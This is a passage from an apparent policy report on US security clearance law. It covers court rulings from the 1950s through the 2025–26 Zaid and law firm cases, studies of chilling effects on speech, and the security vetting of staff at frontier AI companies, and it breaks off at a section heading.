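In *Cole v. Young* (1956), a case brought by a food and drug inspector, the Supreme Court limited the purges. It held that Congress had meant Public Law 733, the basis for Eisenhower's summary dismissals, to cover only jobs that affected national security. An agency therefore had to find that an employee's position was sensitive before it could use the law, and this requirement protected most of the civil service. The ruling did not help people in sensitive jobs, and Congress could still extend the law to other positions.

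John Service, the China specialist, won his case because the State Department had not followed its own regulations. Congress had given the Secretary of State "absolute discretion" to dismiss employees, but the department's regulations required a decision on the full record and did not let the Secretary override a favorable finding by his own officials. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the department had to obey those regulations while they remained in force. If the department had repealed them before dismissing Service, he would probably have lost.

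*Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959) applied the same principle to an employee whom the government could have dismissed without giving a reason. William Vitarelli worked for the Interior Department in the Pacific islands. The department dismissed him as a security risk, but broke its own rules for security hearings. Officials questioned him at length about his political beliefs and asked whether he was religious. The Court ordered the department to reinstate him, though it accepted that the department could still dismiss him later by lawful means.

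William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, ran a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the government revoked his clearance, using statements from people he had never seen. He lost his $18,000 job and ended up as a draftsman earning $4,400. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Court held that neither the president nor Congress had clearly authorized a program that took away people's livelihoods without letting them confront their accusers. It did not decide whether a clearly authorized program would be constitutional. Eisenhower gave that authorization eight months later in Executive Order 10865.

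Ruling on procedure let the justices help employees without contradicting the president about who was dangerous. But an administration could usually fix a procedural fault by rewriting a rule or holding another hearing. Service and Vitarelli got their jobs back, while officials who wanted to dismiss other critics learned mainly to follow procedure more carefully.

### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

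Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that serviced nuclear missile submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, and he lost his job because every post at the base required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled 5-3 that the board could not review the substance of the Navy's decision about his clearance. This is the case that government lawyers cite whenever someone challenges a revocation, and its argument has four steps:

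1. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, which includes the power to control access to national security information. Nobody has a right to a clearance.
2. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether a person might compromise secrets in the future, possibly under pressure. It need not involve any finding that the person has done wrong.
3. Outsiders without the necessary expertise cannot reliably judge that prediction, or decide how much risk an agency should accept.
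4. An outside body should therefore not review the decision unless Congress has specifically authorized it to.

The argument is strong when the dispute is about risk. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 3% chance that an engineer with heavy debts will sell secrets. A judge has no good way to show that the figure should be 1% or that 3% is acceptable, and won't have to deal with the consequences of a leak.

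Each step is open to objection, though. Congress also legislates about clearances, as it did in 1994, so the president's control is not exclusive in practice. Judges predict dangerousness when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought Congress had already authorized review by giving dismissed employees a hearing before the board.

More importantly, the argument does not deal with motive. Whether an official revoked a clearance out of spite is a question about the past, and courts regularly answer such questions in employment cases. Nobody had accused the Navy of punishing Egan for his opinions, and the Navy had given him a chance to respond. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia emphasized that the Supreme Court had called the question in *Egan* "narrow".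 The Supreme Court had also assumed that the board could check whether an employee had received the required procedural protections.

### Why motive is hard to separate from risk

*Webster v. Doe*, which the Court decided four months after *Egan*, seems to leave more room for judicial review. The CIA had dismissed a technician after he told it he was gay. The National Security Act let the director dismiss any employee whenever he "deemed" it advisable, and the Court held that this wording left judges no standard for reviewing the decision under ordinary administrative law. But the Court allowed him to bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out.

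The two cases therefore start from opposite presumptions. Under *Egan*, an outside body can review a clearance decision only if Congress has clearly authorized it, whereas courts can hear constitutional claims under *Webster* unless Congress has clearly barred them. *Webster* was about a dismissal, and the justices did not say which presumption applies when someone claims that revoking a clearance violated the First Amendment.

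Under the legal test for retaliation, a court may have to review the security judgment itself, which *Egan* forbids. A plaintiff has to show that officials acted because of protected speech and would not have done the same thing anyway. If the government says it would have revoked the clearance over the plaintiff's foreign contacts, the court must decide whether those contacts were a good enough reason.

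Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American citizen and physicist at a naval nuclear laboratory near Pittsburgh, had publicly criticized American foreign policy and the FBI's treatment of Muslims. The Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008 and, citing national security, refused him a hearing. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that it could consider his First Amendment claim but that he could not win, because deciding whether the department would have revoked the clearance anyway would mean reviewing its reasons, which the court could not do.

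The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, has tried to separate clearance decisions from the methods officials use to reach them, so that courts can review the methods without deciding who should have access. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), it allowed federal employees to challenge questions on a clearance form that they said violated their privacy and their right against self-incrimination. Judge Raymond Randolph reasoned that even if a president had unreviewable power over clearances, investigators could not search employees' homes without warrants.

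The same court extended this approach to people who report security concerns. Wilfred Rattigan, a Black FBI official who had converted to Islam, said colleagues had reported him to the bureau's security division in retaliation for a discrimination complaint. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the court held that *Egan* protected the trained staff who decide clearance cases, but not an employee who knowingly gave them false information. This narrow exception does not cover a colleague who reports a true but trivial fact out of spite, because the court did not want to discourage honest reports.

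Other courts have allowed claims about an employer's actions connected to a clearance decision, without reviewing the decision itself. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), an engineer of Iranian descent said that the defense contractor Raytheon had dismissed him for lacking a clearance but had kept other engineers who also lacked one. The federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed to hear the claim, since it did not have to question the government's decision, but ruled for Raytheon because he had too little evidence. In *Toy v. Holder* (2013), the appeals court in New Orleans held that *Egan* did not cover a supervisor's decision to bar a contractor from an FBI building.

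*Lee v. Garland* (2024) is the main obstacle for people who say officials revoked their clearances for a forbidden reason. Jason Lee lost his clearance and his job at the FBI after failing polygraph tests, and he alleged discrimination and retaliation for protected speech. The D.C. Circuit refused to hear his constitutional claims because it considered them political questions, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. It said there were "no manageable standards" for judging clearance decisions unless Congress supplied some. But the court also cited *Greenberg* with approval, so challenges to methods are still possible.

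Under these rulings, a modern Oppenheimer could probably challenge the FBI's eavesdropping on his lawyers. But he could not ask a court to decide whether Lewis Strauss wanted to get rid of him, because the Atomic Energy Commission had heard weeks of evidence about him and made an individual finding.

### *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*

Zaid had worked with classified information for about three decades and held a clearance for more than two. He advises intelligence officers, soldiers and contractors, often on complaints against the government. In 2019 he represented the intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to the first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" and later suggested that the whistleblower's lawyer should be sued, "maybe for treason".

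In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who feared reprisals for investigating the Capitol attack. Four days later a news report said that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance. In March Tulsi Gabbard announced on social media that she had revoked it, and Trump then listed him in the memorandum. In a later interview Gabbard agreed that the revocations had been "fun".

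The loss damaged Zaid's practice almost immediately. Agencies denied him access to a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file, and told him to disregard classified information he had already learned. He could not attend the classified parts of a client's interview with a congressional committee, and he turned new clients away. One client told the court that he trusted no other lawyer who had the right experience and a clearance.

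Zaid sued on May 5, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. The government cited *Egan* and *Lee* to argue that the court had no authority to hear the case. On December 23, Judge Ali rejected that argument and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that protects a plaintiff while a lawsuit continues.

Ali accepted that he could not decide whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets. But nobody in the government had made that decision. The government's lawyers conceded at a hearing that the agencies had revoked the clearance without any of the usual process. Trump's memorandum did not mention national security, only the "national interest", which Ali thought too broad to count as a judgment about Zaid. He concluded that the government had imposed a summary penalty, and that a court could ask whether the Constitution allowed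 one.

This distinction also got Ali past the problem that had defeated El-Ganayni. The government suggested that it might have acted to protect classified information, but it offered no evidence that anyone had considered whether Zaid threatened it. There was no competing security judgment for Ali to weigh. He found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was "the sole reason" for the summary revocation, and that Zaid would probably win on three grounds:

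- **Free speech.** The First Amendment protects a lawyer's petitions to courts and agencies, and officials had penalized Zaid for them.
- **Due process.** Officials had publicly attacked his reputation and shut him out of his chosen career without giving him any procedure.
- **Right to counsel.** His clients had lost the lawyer they wanted, and retribution was not an acceptable reason for depriving them of him.

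The due process ruling depended partly on what officials had said publicly. Ali agreed that a revocation does not ordinarily harm someone's reputation enough to create a claim, but Zaid had one because Trump had talked of treason and a press release from Gabbard's office had accused the people on the list of abusing public trust. A private letter from the CIA might have damaged his practice just as much and left him with a weaker case.

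Ali also refused to dismiss a claim that the agencies had broken existing clearance rules. The agencies argued that the president's memorandum superseded those rules, but Trump had told them to act "consistent with existing law". A future president could leave out that phrase, or expressly suspend the rules for the people listed.

The injunction covered only Zaid, although Trump's memorandum had named fourteen other people (Associated Press, 2025). It took effect on January 13, 2026. The government told the court that it would comply while it appealed, according to Law360's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*.

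The order also left agencies free to suspend or revoke Zaid's clearance again for reasons independent of the memorandum, as long as they followed the ordinary process. Ali had little choice, since a lawyer who wins a retaliation case might still mishandle classified information later. But an official who wanted revenge could search Zaid's record for a foreign contact or a late tax payment, send him a statement of reasons, and let him appeal. If the agency then revoked the clearance, a court probably could not examine why the agency had searched his record, because of *Lee*.

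Ali's approach therefore protects best against the crudest punishments. This is still useful, because the ordinary process forces an agency to find a reason and lets other officials object to it. In the 1950s, boards repeatedly cleared Peters and Edward Condon when more powerful people wanted them removed. The protection is weaker against an agency head, who can decide the appeal.

It is less clear how Ali's reasoning would apply to Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, because the Pentagon gave a security reason specific to him, the alleged leak about Air Force One. A court might find that this was an individual assessment, however hasty, and decline to review it further.

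### The law firm orders

By the time Ali ruled, four other judges in his court had reached similar conclusions about executive orders that Trump signed against law firms in March and April 2025. According to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*, he targeted Perkins Coie over its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and its hiring of the research firm behind the Steele dossier. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers from Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in that election. Susman Godfrey had represented the voting machine maker Dominion in a defamation suit against Fox News.

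Trump suspended the clearances of the firms' employees, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and told government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. These measures threatened even the firms' work that involved no secrets, since clients with federal contracts might choose other lawyers to protect those contracts. Nine other firms made deals with the White House to avoid similar orders.

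The four firms sued separately and won. In *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that every court to consider one of the orders had found "grave constitutional violations" and permanently blocked it in full. Judge Richard Leon of the same court took a similar view in *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), treating the order against WilmerHale as an attack on the independence of the legal profession.

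The judges gave slightly different reasons why *Egan* did not bar review. Beryl Howell, in the Perkins Coie case, wrote that reviewing a general policy could not entangle a court in national security if the government did not claim national security as its motive. John Bates, in the Jenner & Block case, and Leon focused on the process, or lack of it, by which Trump had suspended the clearances. AliKhan held that *Lee* did not protect a blanket revocation that had nothing to do with national security.

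The firms' argument is stronger when an order covers everyone at a firm, including people who joined after the offending case or had no part in it, because it is then very unlikely that anyone assessed each person's reliability. Trump's order against SentinelOne's staff has the same weakness. An appeals court could still treat the clearances separately from the rest of each order, because *Egan* does not cover access to ordinary federal buildings or the choice of contractors. The firms could then lose on clearances but keep most of their victory.

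In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals, then reversed that decision a day later without explaining why. In a brief it filed that week, the department argued that courts "cannot tell the President how to handle national security clearances", according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*.

### The appeal

Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the law firm appeals and Zaid's on May 14, 2026. President Obama had appointed Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard, and Trump had appointed Neomi Rao. Abhishek Kambli argued the law firm cases for the government. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told the court that a president could revoke someone's clearance because of their race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and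 that no court could review the decision.

Pillard asked what would happen if a Democratic president declared that any lawyer who represented a Republican was a threat to national security. Kambli agreed that courts could not review revocations made on that ground either. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and a change in the law by Congress, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

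Part of the government's position is already law in the D.C. Circuit, which has long refused to hear employment discrimination claims that attack the basis for a clearance decision. *Lee* applied the same bar to constitutional claims. If an adjudicator reviews a file and revokes a clearance, the employee generally cannot get a court to decide whether race was the real reason. Kambli wanted the court to extend this bar to cases in which no adjudicator had reviewed anything.

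There is a reasonable argument that courts should not examine the motive when the president orders a revocation. Adjudicators get their authority from the president, and it would be odd if their decisions were unreviewable but the president's were not. Almost anyone who loses a clearance can also allege a bad motive. If the allegation were enough to start a lawsuit, plaintiffs would demand documents and testimony about why the government distrusted them, and some of the true reasons would be secret.

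But the remedies Kambli proposed are poor substitutes for a court. Congress is unlikely to impeach a president over one engineer's clearance, and most voters will never hear about it. A president who openly demanded bribes for clearances could do great harm before the next election. Legislation is the most realistic of the three, and *Lee* left room for it, but Congress would have to pass a bill that the president might veto.

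Paul Clement, Solicitor General under President George W. Bush, argued for the four firms. He said lawyers cannot represent clients zealously "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals", according to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026).

Zaid's lawyers made a narrower argument. Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid* that the government no longer disputed Ali's finding that nobody had assessed Zaid individually. At the hearing, Rao pressed Abbe Lowell on whether courts had any role at all, and Srinivasan asked how this case differed from the ones they could not review. Lowell replied that agencies normally investigate first and involve the president only if necessary. "Here was the reverse," he said in a remark quoted in Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney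 targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*, meaning that Trump had made the decision and told the agencies to carry it out.

The court had still not ruled in the law firm cases on November 19, 2026. Simson (2026) reports that Clement said that day he could envision the administration going to the Supreme Court if it lost, particularly if the judges were divided. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in September a divided panel of the same court accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Anthropic's AI models from its supply chain. That case was about a supplier and did not settle how courts should treat an individual's clearance.

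If the government wins on reviewability, Zaid will lose the injunction's protection, and a president will be able to punish critics within the jurisdiction of Washington's courts without having to invent a security reason. If Zaid wins on Ali's reasoning, officials will have to assess people individually before they can rely on *Egan*, but they will not have to prove to a court that the assessment was honest.

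### When an agency breaks its own rules

An employee can sometimes win without raising motive, as Service and Vitarelli did. Nineteen intelligence officers at the CIA and Gabbard's office tried this in 2025. They were career staff with temporary assignments to diversity programs, and the agencies decided to dismiss them after Trump ordered the government to close those programs. Neither agency accused them of misconduct or poor performance.

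The statute at issue in *Webster* gives the agencies very broad power to dismiss people. But under a CIA regulation that both agencies used, employees whose jobs disappeared could get help finding another post, and employees could appeal most dismissals internally. The CIA refused to provide either. A district judge in Virginia ordered the agencies to follow the regulation, and in July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the order 2–1.

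Berner's (2026) majority opinion in *Doe v. Office of the Director of National Intelligence* accepted that the officers had no right to keep their jobs. It held that they had a right to the two procedures, because the regulation made the procedures mandatory, and that denying them probably violated due process. The agencies objected that an appeal would be pointless because it would go to the director who had ordered the dismissals. Berner answered that a director might reconsider, and that some officers might find other posts.

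Judge Paul Niemeyer, dissenting, relied on other parts of the regulation, which let the director dismiss anyone "without regard to any procedural steps" and disclaimed any property interest. He thought the procedures bound lower-ranking officials but not the director, and he argued that a procedure cannot itself be property. His reading seriously challenges the majority's. In August the agencies asked the court to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *Intel Agencies Want 4th Circuit To Rehear Split Panel's DEIA Worker Firing* (2026).

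A claim that an agency broke its own regulation is easier to prove than retaliation. The officers needed only the regulation and the CIA's refusal to follow it, not evidence of motive such as a hostile speech or a compromising email. The remedy is also modest, because the directors can still reject the appeals after considering them and dismiss the officers, and they can rewrite the regulation for everyone else.

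The decision would also be of little help to an intelligence officer whose agency revoked their clearance before dismissing them. The CIA's regulation denies the internal appeal to anyone dismissed "because of revocation of access to classified information". Such an officer would have to rely on the separate procedures for clearance cases. A court can check whether the agency followed those procedures but, under *Egan*, cannot decide whether its security judgment was right.

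## Whether fear of losing a clearance silences other people

Winning a lawsuit over a clearance mainly helps the person who sued. Colleagues who heard about the revocation may already have decided to keep their objections to themselves for fear of being next, and a judge can't order them to speak up. This silence among people who haven't been punished is called a chilling effect.

The effect on other people could matter more than the revocations themselves. Trump and Gabbard named roughly a hundred people in 2025, while about four million others are eligible for access to classified information. But nobody seems to have measured how much clearance revocations alone deter others from speaking. The closest studies concern loyalty investigations, blacklists and research grants, which also threatened people's livelihoods.

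### Why silence is hard to measure

An analyst who leaves an awkward paragraph out of a report rarely records the omission or her reason for it. She may have been afraid, but she may also have changed her mind or thought nobody would read it. Even the political dismissals of the 1950s left poor records. The historian Ellen Schrecker points out in *Blacklists and Other Economic Sanctions* that employers hid the dismissals to avoid accusations of violating civil liberties, and the people they dismissed hid them to find other work.

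Broad changes in what people write about are easier to see but harder to explain. *Anticommunism and Academia* argues that anticommunism had a lasting effect on American research, making it less political. *McCarthyism and the Mathematization of Economics* (Weintraub 2016) examines the related claim that fear pushed economists toward mathematics. A frightened economist could have used equations for protection, but one who simply found them useful would have written much the same papers.

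To separate fear from other motives, a researcher needs to know how people behaved before the threat and how similar people with less to lose behaved after it. The two main studies from the 1950s had no measurements from before the threat.

### Federal employees in 1951

For *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952), the psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed 70 professional employees from more than a dozen federal agencies, along with 15 university teachers. Each interview began with an imaginary case in which a loyal colleague, who has an offer of a job outside government, learns that a friendly neighbor has been accused of being a Communist. Jahoda and Cook asked whether he should take the job, go to the security officers, or wait.

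Many of the employees described their own precautions. One had burned his old copies of *New Masses*, a Communist magazine, when he moved house. Several thought it safer to buy *The Nation*, a left-wing weekly, from a newsstand than to subscribe. One had started taking an earlier bus to work because regular passengers on his usual one talked about politics.

Some of the changes affected the government's work. One employee remembered that a year or two earlier, colleagues had argued about whether the United Nations should admit Communist China. If anyone proposed it in his office now, he said, "I would not believe my ears." Another official said his department avoided hiring anyone who might not be a conservative, mainly for fear of Congress. The department told these applicants only that someone else had filled the job, so they could not have known why they were rejected.

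Jahoda and Cook suspected that people became most fearful after watching a colleague suffer through an investigation, even if the board cleared him. The colleague might have slept badly for months and spent hundreds of dollars on a lawyer, and he would still be wondering when the charges would come back. Critics of the program could spread the fear too, because telling friends about an absurd charge, such as the one against a man whose neighbor had mistaken a Zionist meeting for a Communist one, also showed them how little it took to get into trouble. This suggests that an agency can frighten its staff with a long suspension, even if it never revokes anyone's clearance.

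The study is good evidence that some employees censored themselves, but it can't show how many. Jahoda and Cook did not seek a representative sample, and they relied on people's memories of their past behavior. Their interviewees were also reacting to Senator McCarthy, state investigations and private blacklists, and seldom distinguished these from the official program. On the other hand, the most frightened people may not have taken part. One man refused because he did not know whether the government approved of the study. A few years later, *Morale in the Federal Civil Service*, a follow-up article, still offered suggestions instead of exact figures and noted that apparently nobody else had been able to study the question since.

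### Professors in 1955

In the spring of 1955, interviewers for the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens questioned a much larger sample, 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges. Robert Hutchins, whose foundation paid for the survey, had claimed that the entire teaching profession was intimidated.

*Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* (Tiede, 2022) reports that about half of the professors in Lazarsfeld's study were neither worried nor taking precautions. A third were worried but had not changed their behavior, and a sixth were worried and had become more cautious, for example by toning down something they had written. The professors had some reason to worry. *A New Study Shows What Happened*, a review of Lazarsfeld's book, reports that he counted 990 incidents that threatened a teacher's career.

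Hutchins had exaggerated, but whether a sixth is a lot depends on how many professors were cautious before the investigations began, and nobody had asked. Two prominent social scientists who reviewed the book disagreed about whether it supported him.

New Geography's *The Scared Professors* compares the 9% of faculty in 1955 who had toned down their writing for fear of controversy with 35% in a recent survey by a free speech group. Professors today may worry more about students or colleagues than about Congress, so the comparison doesn't prove that the 1950s were mild, but it suggests that some of the caution Lazarsfeld found would have existed without McCarthy.

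In the survey, professors who were more tolerant of Communists and radical student groups were also more apprehensive. The better colleges had more of these professors, so apprehension rose with the quality of the college, but it fell again at the very best ones. Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist who advised on the survey, suggested that administrators there were more willing to defend their staff.

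The government had threatened to revoke Stouffer's own clearance as a Defense Department consultant while he was preparing a study of public attitudes toward communism, but Harvard kept him on. The survey did not measure administrators' conduct directly, so his explanation is only a hypothesis. It does fit Jahoda and Cook's interviews, in which several people said they would fight a false charge only if they were sure of their superiors' support.

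### Blacklists and grants

More recent studies do have comparison groups. *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) matched 119 actors accused of Communist ties with 953 former costars of similar age and experience. The two groups' careers had followed similar trends until 1950. Over the next five years, the accused appeared in about 0.9 fewer films and television episodes a year than their costars, a gap roughly equal to the average actor's yearly total in the sample.

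Audiences do not seem to have caused this. *Red Channels*, a booklet published in June 1950, listed alleged Communists in broadcasting. Films involving people on the list earned no less at the box office in the weeks after the booklet appeared. Tan and Wang conclude that studios and sponsors dropped the accused because they feared a boycott, not because they had lost money. On that account, the chilling effect also reached employers, who passed the punishment on to their staff.

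Tan and Wang also used software to score how closely each film resembled known progressive and conservative ones. American films became markedly less progressive after 1950 and recovered late in the decade. In 2024 they described this as a chilling effect on filmmakers whom nobody had accused. In their 2025 revision they treat the evidence for McCarthyism's role as only suggestive, which is the better reading because the blacklist had put many progressive screenwriters out of work. Films would probably have changed somewhat even if nobody else had been afraid.

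The best evidence that people censor themselves before anyone punishes them comes from economists. In February 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research, and other agencies began scrutinizing grants that used words such as "diversity" and "climate change". *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examined 14,412 economics working papers from 2020 to 2025. It compared authors at universities that relied heavily on the NSF with those at universities that relied on it less. It used a language model to exclude unrelated uses of the flagged words, such as "equity" meaning shares in a company.

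After the list came out, the chance that an abstract used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points at the NSF-reliant universities relative to the others. This is a large drop, since at most about 15% of all the papers used a flagged word in one of those senses. The wording also changed in papers with no NSF funding of their own, although the government had no direct power over them. The researchers were probably thinking about future grants.

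Rohner and colleagues measured a difference between two groups, which doesn't show how much economists censored themselves overall. The drop also came within months, and most economics papers take years, so economists may have changed their wording or held papers back more than they changed what they studied. Still, cleared employees have at least as much reason to be careful, because an intelligence analyst who loses a clearance usually loses the job too, while an economist can usually keep a job after losing a grant.

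Investigations can discourage association as well as speech. Starting in 2018, the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, investigated hundreds of scientists over foreign ties. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that American scientists with collaborators in China then published 1.9% less than those with collaborators elsewhere, and that their citation rate fell by 7.1%. The effects are small, and worsening relations between the two countries may explain part of them.

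### Scientists after the Oppenheimer decision

The government's treatment of Oppenheimer did not silence scientists at first. At Los Alamos, where staff generally needed clearances themselves, the physicist Fred Ribe organized a petition against the decision against him. He collected 494 signatures, including his own, according to *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* (Jaeggli, 2022). The signers sent it to President Eisenhower and the Atomic Energy Commission. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Those Who Believed* says that they risked their careers, a plausible judgment, though one made later. Signing with hundreds of colleagues was safer than objecting alone, because the laboratory could hardly have run without them.

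Scientists outside the laboratory protested too. The Gray board had warned them not to treat its verdict as applying to their whole profession, but Time reported that they ignored it. On June 3, 1954, the Federation of American Scientists called for a review of the entire security program, which it said was "now motivated more by the risks of politics" than by the risk of leaks (*Protest by U.S. Scientists*). Other organizations were more careful. Buser's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* describes how scientific societies weighed what to do.

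The leading scientists also kept advising the government. Isidor Rabi, Norris Bradbury and Hans Bethe had all testified in Oppenheimer's defense at the hearing. Rabi went on chairing the Commission's advisory committee until 1956, and Bradbury remained director of Los Alamos until 1970. Bethe joined the science advisory committee that Eisenhower set up in 1957, and worked on a possible ban on nuclear tests. In 1968 he publicly criticized the government's plans for missile defense.

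These careers are strong evidence that the case did not silence scientists in general. But Rabi and Bethe were famous professors who could return to their universities if they lost their access. There is no comparable record of the younger physicists who decided never to advise the government, or who advised it and kept their doubts to themselves. Oppenheimer himself rarely spoke in public about nuclear policy after 1954.

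Later recollections are harder to use. More than thirty years afterward, the biochemist John Edsall described the alarm at a scientific meeting in April 1954, just as the Oppenheimer story broke. Edsall's *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab* attributes the alarm mainly to a rumor that respected researchers were losing public grants for unclassified work. Someone who was there might easily have remembered the threat to grants and the threat to clearances as one. The historian Lawrence Badash draws a more hopeful lesson in *Science in the McCarthy Period*, describing the era as a "training ground" for scientists as public citizens. Both accounts could be true of different people. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, Physics World's review of a 1999 history by Jessica Wang, remarks that even most historians of science knew little about what happened to scientists other than Oppenheimer in the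 period.

### Law firms and intelligence analysts since 2025

The law firms that Trump threatened in 2025 offer a rough comparison between giving in and fighting. Nine firms settled, together promising about $940 million of free legal work. One of them, Paul Weiss, was already under an executive order, which Trump withdrew after the firm promised $40 million of work for causes that both sides supported. The four firms that sued made no such promises, and judges blocked the orders against them.

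The settlements show that the threats worked, but not that fear of losing clearances was the reason. Trump had also threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Many of the firms that settled earned much of their money from corporate deals, so losing nervous clients would have hurt them far more than losing a few lawyers' clearances. A firm could also settle and still take cases against the government. A list of such cases that each firm turned down would be better evidence of a chilling effect, but firms have no reason to publish one.

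The threat to clearances may still outlast the rest of the orders. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, reports that the appeals judges spent much of a roughly two-hour hearing on clearances. Morgan, whose organization supported the firms, thought the judges were inclined to reject everything else in the orders. If they do but leave the clearance suspensions in place, firms that handle classified cases will have a reason for caution that other firms lack.

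There is much less evidence about intelligence analysts. Burgess, in *Clearance as Retribution*, writes that Gabbard's revocations send "a chilling message" to people in the profession. He worked at the CIA for more than thirty years and knows its culture, but he is predicting how other people will react. There seems to be no published survey of serving analysts on this question, and those who are afraid would have the least reason to answer one. Analysts also generally need their agency's approval to publish anything about their work, so their public silence is weak evidence either way.

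### Who is easiest to silence

Many of the people Trump and Gabbard punished became more outspoken. John Brennan kept attacking Trump, Harry Hannah published an account of his removal, and Mark Zaid sued and won. This doesn't rule out a chilling effect on the people who were watching, but a target who fights back can also encourage others. The university teachers whom Jahoda and Cook interviewed drew confidence from professors at the University of California who had refused to sign an anti-Communist oath. Federal employees seldom mentioned such examples.

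One of those employees thought that people should fight if they could afford it and were "well known and respected in their fields". Another would have advised a stenographer with a family to find a new job as soon as she received a letter of inquiry. They were probably right about who could resist. A retired CIA director has a pension and an audience, and no longer needs access to secrets for his work. A mid-career analyst may have spent fifteen years on skills that are useful only in classified work, and few people outside the agency would notice if she lost her clearance.

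Tan and Wang found that experienced and Oscar-nominated actors were more likely than others to face accusations. Prominent people may be the most attractive targets, even though their less prominent colleagues are easier to silence.

A supportive boss can partly protect an employee in a weak position, as Stouffer thought had happened at the best universities. That support helps less when someone above the boss controls the clearance. The acting head of the NSA, for example, failed to save Vinh Nguyen's job.

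## Security vetting of AI company staff and the case for extending it

Vinh Nguyen's job at the NSA required a clearance, so he lost the job when he lost the clearance. Most of the people who build the most capable AI models work for private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and need no clearance, as no general rule in American law requires one for frontier AI research. The companies screen their own staff, and in June 2026 the government offered to help them. A week later, the government used export law to cut off one company's foreign employees from that company's two newest models.

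### Who holds a clearance now

AI company staff need clearances when they do classified work for the government. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos and said researchers with clearances would advise on the model's use in nuclear security. Engineers who maintain a model on a classified network need clearances too. No public count of employees with clearances seems to exist, but they are probably a small minority, because agencies sponsor only people who have classified work to do.

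Indirect but fairly strong evidence suggests that no broader vetting requirement applies. At the end of November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility, "not a private business decision". OpenAI also employed an engineer with Saudi citizenship until October 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that non-citizens are ineligible for clearances, though agencies can sometimes give them limited access without one.

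More researchers may soon hold clearances while keeping their company jobs. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told officials to start building a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on when needed. LawAI had proposed a similar corps whose members would be cleared in advance. It estimates that getting a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes six months to more than a year, which is too slow in a crisis.

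### What the companies check themselves

The companies have built a rough equivalent of the clearance system. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and has told investors it expects people to keep applying under false identities. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, which enforces need-to-know without clearances.

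The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that explicit counterintelligence jobs at frontier AI companies have become common only in the last couple of years, and that most pay $200,000 to $500,000.

A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it cannot see what an intelligence agency knows about the applicant's foreign contacts. State law can also restrict vetting. Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security, describes a California law that requires employers who commission a background report from an outside investigator to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and let the applicant ask for a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, since a suspected agent could read the assessment. The same right also lets an honest applicant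 find and correct a mistake.

### The offer of government help

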